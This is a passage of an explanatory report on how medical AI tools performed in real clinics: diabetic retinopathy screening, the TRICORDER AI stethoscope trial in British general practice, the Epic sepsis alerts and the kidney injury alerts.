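The first column is what an accuracy study reports. The second is roughly what the Thai protocol required at first. That approach finds nearly everyone with the disease, but it sends 210 more people to a specialist, 185 of whom have no referable retinopathy. The approach in the third column avoids those journeys but misses 28 of the 120 people with the disease. The model is the same in all three columns, and the results differ because of the clinic's rule for rejected images.

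The true burden in such a clinic could be heavier than this, because each patient has two eyes. If a system rejects 21% of images and rejections are independent between eyes, the share of patients with at least one rejected image is 1 − 0.79², or 38%. If a patient's two images are always accepted or rejected together, the share stays at 21%. Both photographs are taken in the same room by the same person, so the true share is probably between these two figures.

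Loosening the threshold would not have solved this safely. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues asked specialists to settle a sample of disputes over whether an image was gradable, they sided with the model 71% of the time and with the regional grader 29%. The nurses may still have been right about many of the patients. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first screening gave ungradable images. At the next screening, 62% had no retinopathy, 10% had some, and 28% had ungradable images again. So most such patients may not need a specialist's appointment, but a service cannot simply send them all home. (An eye that repeatedly gives a cloudy picture may also have a cataract, which needs attention for its own sake.)

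Google's team changed the protocol during the study so that eye specialists would review ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records and refer only the people who seemed to need it. Beede says that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. It gave some work back to the specialists, who were scarce, but a doctor can review a photograph in far less time than a patient spends on a day's journey. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to handle imperfect images.

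### The prospective study

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy study that ran alongside the fieldwork. It analysed 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model gave its result immediately, and regional retinal specialists read every image as a safety check. For vision-threatening disease, the model had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists.

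The model was accurate in the Thai clinics as well as on stored photographs. Staff referred 31.5% of patients for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable images or poor eyesight, which is a lot of appointments for a country with so few specialists. Image rejection rates ranged from 8% to 39%, according to *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. The same model was used throughout, so differences that large presumably came from the rooms, cameras, staff and patients.

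The study had no comparison group without the model, so it could not show whether using it helped more people reach treatment. A commentary by Yuan and Lee (2022), *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, described better attendance and more efficient use of staff as "implied but unproven". It added that a patient who accepts a referral may still find no specialist care available.

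### Similar systems in 2025 and 2026

ARDA's accuracy has remained high. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) tested the algorithm in a clinical setting and found 97.0% sensitivity and 96.4% specificity for severe or proliferative retinopathy.

But products differ considerably. Retinal Physician describes an independent comparison of eight commercial systems on images from 201,438 routine screening visits in London. All eight detected at least 95.8% of proliferative cases, but the share of people with no visible retinopathy whom they flagged ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. In England's programme, humans check whatever a system flags. The best system would have removed 77% of visits from their queue, and the worst 26%. In August 2026, the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* also reported meaningful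 differences among four commercial systems in a Tanzanian population.

Ungradable images remain common. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that they made up 29% and 35% of the total in two American studies of adults, neither of which used drops to widen the pupil. The share was 58% in a 2025 Thai study of ARDA, although staff there began using drops partway through. MDedge reported in 2024 that at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care sites, the setting such systems are meant for, were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics.

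Scotland has used automated triage since 2011, and Singapore uses a semi-automated system nationwide. Established screening programmes elsewhere had not widely adopted such systems by 2026.

### Where an immediate result helped

In the United States, many young people with diabetes never have their eyes photographed, because they are usually sent to a separate appointment for it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial called ACCESS with 164 people aged 8 to 21. Half had their eyes photographed during a visit to their diabetes clinic, and an autonomous AI system gave a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. The others received a referral to an eye-care provider and scripted education about why the examination mattered.

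All 81 participants in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the control group. The AI group's rate was so high largely because the participants were already in the building. Their age also helped, because young eyes are easy to photograph, and every image was usable without eye drops. The Thai clinics had to screen adults with an average age of about 60.

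The trial's second result was that 16 of the 25 people in the AI group with an abnormal screening result (64%) went on to see an eye-care provider. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% of the whole control group, but those 25 people had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the control group had only been told to have a check. About as many people saw a provider in each group, 16 and 18. All 16 in the AI group had an abnormal result, whereas none of the 18 control patients turned out to have the disease.

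Many of the abnormal results were false alarms. Judged against a retinal specialist's review, the system had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 flagged participants had no diabetic eye disease. That many false alarms may be acceptable if it means everyone gets examined, but they would be a bigger problem where the nearest specialist is a day's journey away. Michael Abramoff, who has led the company behind the system, co-wrote the trial paper.

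The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda tested the value of speed more directly. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that 275 of 827 people screened met the criteria for referral according to the AI. Researchers randomly assigned these 275 to hear the result at once or to wait three to five days for a human grader's referral advice. Of those who heard at once, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. The AI had selected the patients in both groups, so better detection cannot explain the difference. The evidence for a difference is modest, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio (1.00 to 2.61) only just excludes no effect.

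A larger trial in Tanzania supports this. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes 2,378 people at screening programmes across 24 hospitals. Half received an immediate AI result and face-to-face counselling. The rest received a phone call after a person had graded their images, typically two to four weeks later according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. Among people with referable disease, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group. Because the trial tested the immediate result and the face-to-face counselling together, it cannot show how much each contributed to the gain.

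Leigh and colleagues pooled ACCESS, RAIDERS and four non-randomised studies, and found that people were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral after AI-assisted screening, though they rate the certainty of this figure as low. The studies varied widely, and several added reminders, phone calls or education only for the AI group. The gains were largest where the old process had referred everyone with diabetes without screening, and smaller where human graders already screened reasonably well.

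The system in Thailand also gave quick results, which sped up referral for people with clear signs of disease. But many patients were quickly told that the system could not read their photograph and that they would have to travel. A fast human grader could also give results on the spot, so the case for having the AI act alone here is largely that the clinic has no such grader.

### What New Zealand had to settle

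New Zealand had advantages that a Thai district clinic lacked, including an established screening service and software that developers had trained on local images. Its health service still struggled to put AI into a pilot project for Pacific communities, where screening rates were low. The plan was to take mobile cameras to seven primary care practices and train *kaiāwhina*, who are lay health workers, to use them. An AI tool would help to grade the images. Dobson, Jin and Whittaker (2026), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand*, collected the problems that the project met over 18 months. The service had to settle:

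- **How images would travel.** Local systems could not share them with other parts of the service. The digital team built workarounds that would not scale up, and a new contract with a multinational company needed long privacy and security reviews.
- **What the output meant.** New Zealand has its own grading scale, while developers usually train and test these tools on American or British ones.
- **Whether the tool suited these patients.** Retinal pigmentation affects how well such models work, and local testing raised doubts even about the tool built with New Zealand data.
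- **Who would take the photographs, and with what help.** The *kaiāwhina* had to produce images good enough for the AI, and a patient whose images fell short might have to come back. They needed several weeks of support on site, more than the project had planned.
- **How patients would return for their next screening.** Staff had to enter each recall by hand.

Staff also worried about their jobs, their workload and who would be liable for the AI's mistakes. Some groups were already in conflict for unrelated reasons, which made it harder to agree on a change. Dobson and colleagues warn that a service that screens more people needs the capacity to grade the extra images and treat the disease it finds. In June 2026 the project team was still working through these problems. Dobson and colleagues think a full national launch without the pilot would probably have failed.

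### Whether anyone kept their sight

None of these trials measured vision. Completing an examination and attending a referral are process measures, although they are closer to a health benefit than accuracy is. Retinopathy usually takes years to threaten sight, and only a small share of screened people would lose their sight in any one year, so a trial that counted cases of blindness would need to be very large and very long.

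Screening can probably save sight when the rest of the service works. England began systematic screening in 2003, with human graders and eye drops to widen the pupil. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. Better diabetes care may have contributed, and the figures come from national records rather than a trial. They support organised screening followed by treatment, and an AI reader might do some of the grading more cheaply or in places without graders.

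Patients may not reach specialist care even after a correct and immediate result. In the Tanzanian trial, 64% of people with referable disease had not reached a specialist clinic within eight weeks, even in the AI group.

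## An AI stethoscope in British general practice

Nurses in the Thai clinics wanted to use the AI but often could not take photographs good enough for it to analyse. General practitioners (GPs) in London had an AI stethoscope that usually got a good recording in 15 seconds, but most practices used it little or gave it up within a year. In a large randomised trial, practices given the device diagnosed no more heart failure than practices without it. It is still disputed whether the device would have helped if doctors had used it more.

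### The device and the appointment

The stethoscope, made by the Californian company Eko Health, is about the size of a playing card. A doctor can listen through it in the ordinary way. It also has a microphone that records heart sounds and electrodes that record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Three algorithms use these recordings to give yes-or-no answers about three conditions:

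- **Heart failure**, in which the heart does not pump blood around the body properly. The algorithm detects only one form, in which the main pumping chamber pushes out 40% or less of its blood with each beat. Roughly half of patients with heart failure have this form.
- **Atrial fibrillation**, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of a stroke. Blood-thinning drugs reduce that risk.
- **Valve disease**, in which one or more heart valves do not work properly, often causing a murmur.

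The case for diagnosing heart failure earlier is strong. The trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), reports that 70–80% of new heart failure diagnoses in Britain come only after an emergency hospital admission. Most of those patients had seen someone in primary care beforehand, when they could have started drugs.

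A GP appointment in Britain usually lasts about ten minutes. To use the AI during one, the doctor has to:

1. open an app on their own phone, which must be paired with the stethoscope in that room and connected to the internet;
2. hold the device still on the upper left of the patient's chest for 15 seconds;
3. try again if the signal is poor;
4. wait for a remote server to return the answers;
5. type the results into the patient's record;
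6. if the answer for heart failure is yes, order a blood test for a hormone that rises in heart failure, and then perhaps a heart scan.

The recording is the quickest step. After the last step, patients face delays, and only 10% of those with suspected heart failure complete the recommended tests and specialist review on time.

### Accuracy before the trial

In *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022) tested the heart failure algorithm on 1,050 people attending for heart scans in London. At the best position on the chest, 93% of recordings were good enough to use. Among those, the algorithm flagged 84 of the 99 people with a weak heart (84.8% sensitivity) and cleared 612 of the 880 others (69.5% specificity). The researchers chose the threshold using the same patients, which tends to make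 a model look slightly more accurate than it is.

Of the 352 people flagged, 84 had a weak heart, so the positive predictive value was 24%. About one in ten of all the patients tested had the condition, a high rate because doctors had already sent them for a scan. If only 2% had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 5%. The trial's researchers therefore say doctors should use the device on people with symptoms and not for routine checks.

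The evidence on valve disease is thinner. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, describes a 2026 study of 357 people aged 50 or over, in which the AI stethoscope had a sensitivity of 92.3%, against 46.2% for a traditional one. Only 13 people had audible valve disease, so the AI stethoscope detected 12 cases and the traditional one detected six. Trained study staff, not GPs, used the AI device, and several authors were current or former employees of the manufacturer.

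### The TRICORDER trial

TRICORDER was a cluster-randomised trial. Between October 2023 and May 2024, the researchers assigned 96 practices in north-west London, with 701,933 registered patients, to receive the stethoscopes. Another 109 practices, with 851,242 patients, carried on as usual.

Each practice in the first group had one in-person training session. The trainers put a stethoscope in every consulting room, installed the app on doctors' phones and left a summary sheet beside each device. The local health service had approved a guideline on what to do after a positive result. Doctors then decided for themselves which patients to examine with the device, as they would outside a trial.

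The main outcome was the number of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records over 12 months. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, by Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (The Lancet, 2026), reports that the rate of diagnosis in the stethoscope practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02) in the intention-to-treat analysis. The device also did not shift diagnoses from hospitals to the community, and Hinze reports no significant increase in diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or valve disease.

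The result was fairly precise. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 22% rise in heart failure diagnoses, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was a rise of only about 2%.

### The patients whom doctors examined

Doctors recorded 12,725 examinations with the device. The researchers also compared patients who had been examined with similar patients in the control practices. The British Heart Foundation, which helped to fund the trial, reports that over the next 12 months the examined patients were:

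- 2.33 times as likely to receive a diagnosis of heart failure;
- 3.45 times as likely to receive one of atrial fibrillation;
- 1.92 times as likely to receive one of valve disease.

These ratios became public at a cardiology conference in 2025, months before the full paper. When the paper came out, Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) led with them again and left out the main result. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, compared the earlier headlines with the intention-to-treat finding.

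The ratios are much weaker evidence than the main result, because practices were randomly assigned to get the device but doctors chose which patients to examine with it. They would naturally choose people who were breathless, tired or swollen around the ankles, and those people are more likely to have heart failure whether or not anyone examines them with AI.

Matching patients on their records removes only part of this difference. Suppose 1,000 people have the same age and medical history, and 100 of them have just become breathless. With or without the device, ten of the breathless people and nine of the other 900 would be diagnosed with heart failure within a year. If doctors use a useless device to examine only the breathless people, 10% of those examined will be diagnosed, compared with 1.9% of a matched group drawn from all 1,000. The device would seem to increase detection more than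 fivefold. The real matching may have worked better than this, but records often give a poor picture of how ill someone looked on the day.

Some of the extra diagnoses may also come from testing more people. A patient whom the device flags should go on to a blood test and perhaps a scan, which can reveal heart failure of any kind, including forms that the algorithm cannot detect. A doctor who simply ordered more blood tests might have found the same cases. StatsChat points out that a doctor can often notice atrial fibrillation, the most important abnormal rhythm, by taking a pulse. The fair comparison is with a doctor who carefully examines the same patient using an ordinary stethoscope.

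An English trial of software that identifies people at high risk of atrial fibrillation had similar results. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related rhythm in 5.63% of high-risk people in the software group and 4.93% in the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Among those in the software group who had the tests, the rate was 9.41%.

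### How rare use dilutes an effect

Supporters of the device attribute the gap between the two results to low use. The 12,725 examinations covered at most 1.8% of the patients registered at the 96 practices, so even a large effect on those patients could barely change the overall result.

Let *s* be the share of all heart failure diagnoses that the examined patients would have accounted for without the device, and let *R* be the factor by which the device multiplies their diagnoses. The total number of diagnoses is then multiplied by

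1 + *s*(*R* − 1)

The table applies this to 100,000 registered patients, with 200 new diagnoses a year without the device, close to the rate in the trial. The example assumes that doctors examine 1,800 people and that the device does multiply diagnoses among them by 2.33.

| Risk of the people examined | Their diagnoses without the device | Their diagnoses with it | Rise in the practice total |
|---|---|---|---|
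| Same as the average patient | 4 | 8 | 2% |
| Five times the average | 18 | 42 | 12% |
| Ten times the average | 36 | 84 | 24% |

In the first row, an effect of 133% among the people examined shrinks to about 2% across the practice, which a trial of this size could not reliably detect.

But the first row is unrealistic. The average adult registered at these practices was about 44 years old, and doctors were supposed to use the device on people with symptoms of heart failure, whose risk should be many times higher. If their risk was five times the average and the device really multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, the total should have risen by about 12%, well outside the trial's confidence interval. At that risk, a 2% rise in the total corresponds to a rise of only about 22% among the people examined.

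This calculation is rough, because doctors examined some patients late in the year, whose diagnoses may have come too late to count, and because a confidence interval can miss the true value. Even so, low use alone probably does not explain the difference between the two results, and much of the 2.33 is likely to reflect which patients doctors chose to examine.

Use of the AI stethoscope was lower than its supporters had hoped, but not lower than the researchers had planned for. They had assumed at least 60 examinations per practice per year, and the average was about 133. Pillay says in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that five practices made 34% of all the recordings. Even so, the other 91 would have averaged about 92 each.

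### Why doctors stopped

The British Heart Foundation says that 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or used them infrequently after 12 months. ICT&health's *AI-stethoscoop werkt, maar heeft weinig invloed op praktijk*, a Dutch account of the trial, reports that 40% stopped completely and another 40% used them little. The two sources probably define infrequent use differently. The 972 clinicians who used the device averaged 13 examinations each, or about one a month.

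In the trial's survey, 61% of clinicians named poor fit with their way of working as an important obstacle. They had to type the AI's answers into the patient record by hand and arrange the next test themselves after a positive answer. Pillay adds that some found it frustrating to try to get a clean signal. Asked what would most improve uptake, clinicians ranked a connection to the record above being paid to use the device. The protocol had listed such a connection as a possible remedy if early use was low. A tool built into the record, like the one in Nairobi's primary care clinics, avoids much of this trouble because it needs no extra step.

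False alarms may also have put doctors off. Blood tests or scans showed that about two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. That compares well with many screening tests, and some false alarms are useful. In the 2022 study, the algorithm flagged 43% of people whose hearts' pumping was mildly reduced, against 26% of those whose pumping was normal. But each false alarm means a further test for a worried patient, and the health service is short of people to do heart scans. A negative result is of limited help because the algorithm is not designed to detect the other forms of heart failure. A doctor who used the device once a month would rarely have seen it find anything, and may reasonably have concluded that it was not worth the trouble.

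### Did the device work?

The investigators think the technology worked and that the problem was the workflow. Patrik Bächtiger, one of the trial's lead researchers, says in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf) that such tools can support earlier detection "only if they are used and properly integrated into everyday clinical workflows".

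The best support for this comes from other trials. The Mayo Clinic's EAGLE trial, in 45 American primary care practices, tested an earlier relative of the same heart failure algorithm on ordinary ECGs. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* reports that doctors newly diagnosed weak pumping in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it. Because the groups were randomised, doctors' choice of patients cannot explain the difference. *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial in Nigeria of AI screening for heart muscle disease linked to pregnancy. An AI stethoscope doubled detection there compared with routine care, according to *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*.

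Pillay attributes the difference between EAGLE and TRICORDER to integration, because in EAGLE the result appeared in the ECG report and an alert in the record recommended a scan. That was probably important, but EAGLE also counted only patients who were having an ECG anyway, so its effect was much less diluted. EAGLE increased diagnoses by about 30%, far less than the 133% in TRICORDER's as-used analysis. The populations and definitions differ, but 30% seems a more believable estimate of how much such an algorithm increases diagnoses when doctors see its output.

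Nobody has shown a benefit from this stethoscope in British general practice. TRICORDER tested a policy of supplying the device with one training session and leaving doctors to use it, which did not increase diagnoses. The trial could not properly test how being examined with the device affects a patient. Another trial could do so by using the stethoscope to record every patient with suspected heart failure and showing the doctor the AI's answer for a random half of them.

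A rise in diagnoses would still be a measure of the process of care, not of patients' health. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither EAGLE nor a later trial in hospital wards was designed to show that patients did better. Effective drugs exist for the form of heart failure that the algorithm detects, so earlier diagnosis could well help patients, but by how much is unknown. Eko Health says practices in South London, Sussex and Wales are now using its devices. If doctors there still have to type in each result and arrange each test themselves, use will probably fall as it did in north-west London.

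## Hospital alerts for sepsis and kidney injury

The GPs in London had to remember to use the AI stethoscope. Hospital alert software instead checks every patient's electronic record in the background and automatically puts warnings on a clinician's screen, but someone still has to read each warning, believe it and do something useful about it.

Large trials have tested alerts for sepsis and kidney injury. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, report about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths a year worldwide. Antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier they are started, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing.

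Acute kidney injury is an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It causes no symptoms of its own, so doctors often miss it. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and fewer than half of those patients have it noted in their records, according to Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*. It has no proven treatment. Doctors look for the cause, stop drugs that may harm the kidneys and correct the patient's fluids.

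An alert for either condition has five parts:

1. a score, which the software calculates from data such as blood pressure and laboratory results;
2. a threshold, above which the score sets off a warning;
3. a message, which may only name the danger or may also suggest what to do;
4. a recipient, such as the patient's nurse or any doctor who opens the record;
5. a response, such as a bedside check, a blood test or an antibiotic.

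### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Epic Systems sells the records software that many American hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan. Their published figures imply these counts:

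| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33%, the specificity 83% and the positive predictive value 12%. The c-statistic was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

As in CLOT, most of the flags were false partly because the condition was uncommon, but this model was also weak. For any test,

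odds of disease after a flag = odds before the flag × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

About one stay involved sepsis for every 14 that did not. The model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of those without it, so a flag multiplied the odds of sepsis by only 1.9, to about one true alarm for every seven false ones. A much better model, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would multiply the odds by 16, and slightly more than half of its alarms would be correct.

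Many correct flags were also of little use, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert could have sped up.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* why Epic's figures differed from Michigan's. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted. The model therefore learned to detect sepsis that clinicians had already found, and its inputs included antibiotic orders.

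A later analysis found that the model did no better than chance on data from before patients had any tests or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports the model's accuracy as 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% before anyone ordered a blood culture (a test for infection).

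*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, in two county emergency departments, the model was about as good at ruling out sepsis as random alerts would have been. The model was inaccurate at these hospitals, and a better process for responding to alerts could not have fixed that. Even if Michigan's staff had responded perfectly to every alert, they would have had no warning for two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

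### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis alert in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the health systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

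| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted, in caught cases | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Alerts to manage for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

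The new version performed better than the old one at all four sites, where the old version's c-statistic ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The new version still performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs that tissues are short of oxygen).

Some patients developed sepsis too early for the model to help. It gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at the four sites met the criteria before then.

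The researchers' definition of sepsis required an order for a culture and antibiotics. Untreated patients with sepsis were therefore counted as not having it, and an alert could create a "case" by prompting a doctor to order both. Alerts probably created few such cases, since recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced.

The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

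### How false alarms lead to alert fatigue

The last row of the table looks much worse than the row for positive predictive value because it counts alerts instead of patients. The model produces up to 96 scores a day for each patient, and an alert counts as correct only if sepsis develops within 12 hours. Suppose a patient crosses the threshold 20 hours before developing sepsis and stays above it. The first eight hours then produce 32 false alarms, although a count by patient would record one correct warning. A patient who stays above the threshold for days and never develops sepsis adds hundreds more false alarms.

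Another validation of the new version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a positive predictive value of 14.5% per stay but only about 4% per score, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital can greatly reduce the number of alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours after the first, but each remaining alert is still likely to be false.

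If a check takes five minutes, 21 to 35 alerts take roughly two to three hours of staff time for each case. A nurse who dismisses every alert will be right most of the time. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings, including important ones, after too many that needed no action. It lowers the sensitivity of the whole system even if the model stays the same. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to workload and fatigue as much as to the model. If staff had acted on only 13% of alerts from a model that caught 33% of cases, they would have acted on about 4% of all cases.

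Alert fatigue also depends on how much time staff have. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first Covid-19 admission, after nurses complained that there were too many. Covid patients often had the abnormal readings that raise a sepsis score, and more than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave died or needed intensive care. But the researchers note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

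Hospitals can limit the harm from too many alerts by raising the alert threshold to match what staff can handle, but they will then miss some cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department that did this after clinicians had stopped paying attention to an earlier alert.

### An accurate alert for kidney injury

The alert in Wilson's trial was hardly ever wrong about whether a patient had acute kidney injury. It went off if a patient's creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past week. Doctors use the same standard definition, so false alarms came almost entirely from laboratory errors. Of the 6,030 patients in the trial, only 11 turned out not to have the condition.

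The trial ran at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island from March 2018 to December 2019. It was led by F. Perry Wilson, whose commentary on the CLOT trial appears earlier. The software randomly assigned each patient to visible or silent alerts. A visible alert popped up whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opened the patient's record. It had an option to add kidney injury to the problem list and a link to a set of suggested tests. Clicking to agree or disagree stopped the alert for 48 hours, but only for that clinician. The software generated 226,316 alerts, including the silent ones, or about 38 per patient, so even a correct alert can become a nuisance.

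The alerts changed care a little. Doctors recorded kidney injury in 70% of patients with visible alerts and 63% of the others, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% compared with 34.8%. They asked for a kidney specialist equally often in both groups. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts and 20.9% of the others died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury.

Deaths were also equal overall, at 8.9% in each group, but the hospitals differed:

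| Deaths within 14 days | Visible alerts | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, about 27 more patients died with the alerts than expected at the usual-care death rate. The relative risk of death was 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). At the teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with the alerts, but the difference could be due to chance.

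### Why more patients may have died

Wilson and colleagues think chance is an unlikely explanation, because a difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. That figure makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they sorted the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Before alerts began at either of the two hospitals where deaths rose, they had planned to compare all six, but their test for any difference in the alerts' effect on deaths across the six gave a borderline p-value of 0.05.

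Two facts favour a real effect. The usual-care death rate at the two hospitals was the same as in the two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low. Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start lowered the relative risk to 1.58 but did not eliminate the increase.

If the harm was real, its cause is unknown. Wilson and colleagues suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, but accounting for fluids, or for patients' breathing and oxygen levels, did not change the result. They also found no sign that other drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert or the number of other alerts explained the harm. But with only 92 deaths at the two hospitals, the analysis could easily have missed a real cause.

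They suggest three other possible explanations they could not test. The alert may have distracted doctors from more urgent problems or pressured them to act when waiting was better, or the smaller hospitals may have lacked safeguards that catch mistakes such as wrong doses. Distraction can explain the difference only if it affected the flagged patient's own care. The same doctors treated both groups, so time taken from other patients would have harmed both groups about equally, and the trial would not have detected that harm.

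The two hospitals may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to teaching. Wilson and colleagues call the finding a reason for further research. It still shows that a hospital cannot assume an accurate alert is harmless. An ethics board had let them run the trial without patients' consent because everyone considered the risk minimal.

### Advice with the warning

The alert told doctors that a patient's kidneys were failing but not how to treat that patient. Wilson's group next tried a more specific message. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested an alert for patients taking drugs that could worsen their kidney injury. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reported that doctors stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients had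 better outcomes.

In the group's Kidney Action Team trial, published in 2024, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each patient's record and sent individual recommendations to the treating team. Doctors did more of what the reviewers advised, but patients were no less likely to die, need dialysis or get worse. A smaller British study, in which someone phoned the treating team with advice, reached similar conclusions, according to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*.

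So poor communication was probably not the whole problem. If doctors can do little to change the course of most kidney injuries, even a good alert with good advice will bring little benefit. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Kidney injury was less likely to get worse when alerts were used, but more patients had dialysis.

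The results of kidney alert studies depend heavily on the study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of the ten earlier non-randomised studies found better outcomes for patients. The three randomised trials had less favourable results. One reason for the difference may be that an alert changes which patients get a diagnosis. Suppose a hospital recognises 100 severe cases a year and 20 of these patients die. If an alert then finds 50 mild cases as well, and one of those patients dies, mortality among recognised cases falls from 20% to 14% even though the alert has saved nobody.

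### TREWS: quick answers and slow ones

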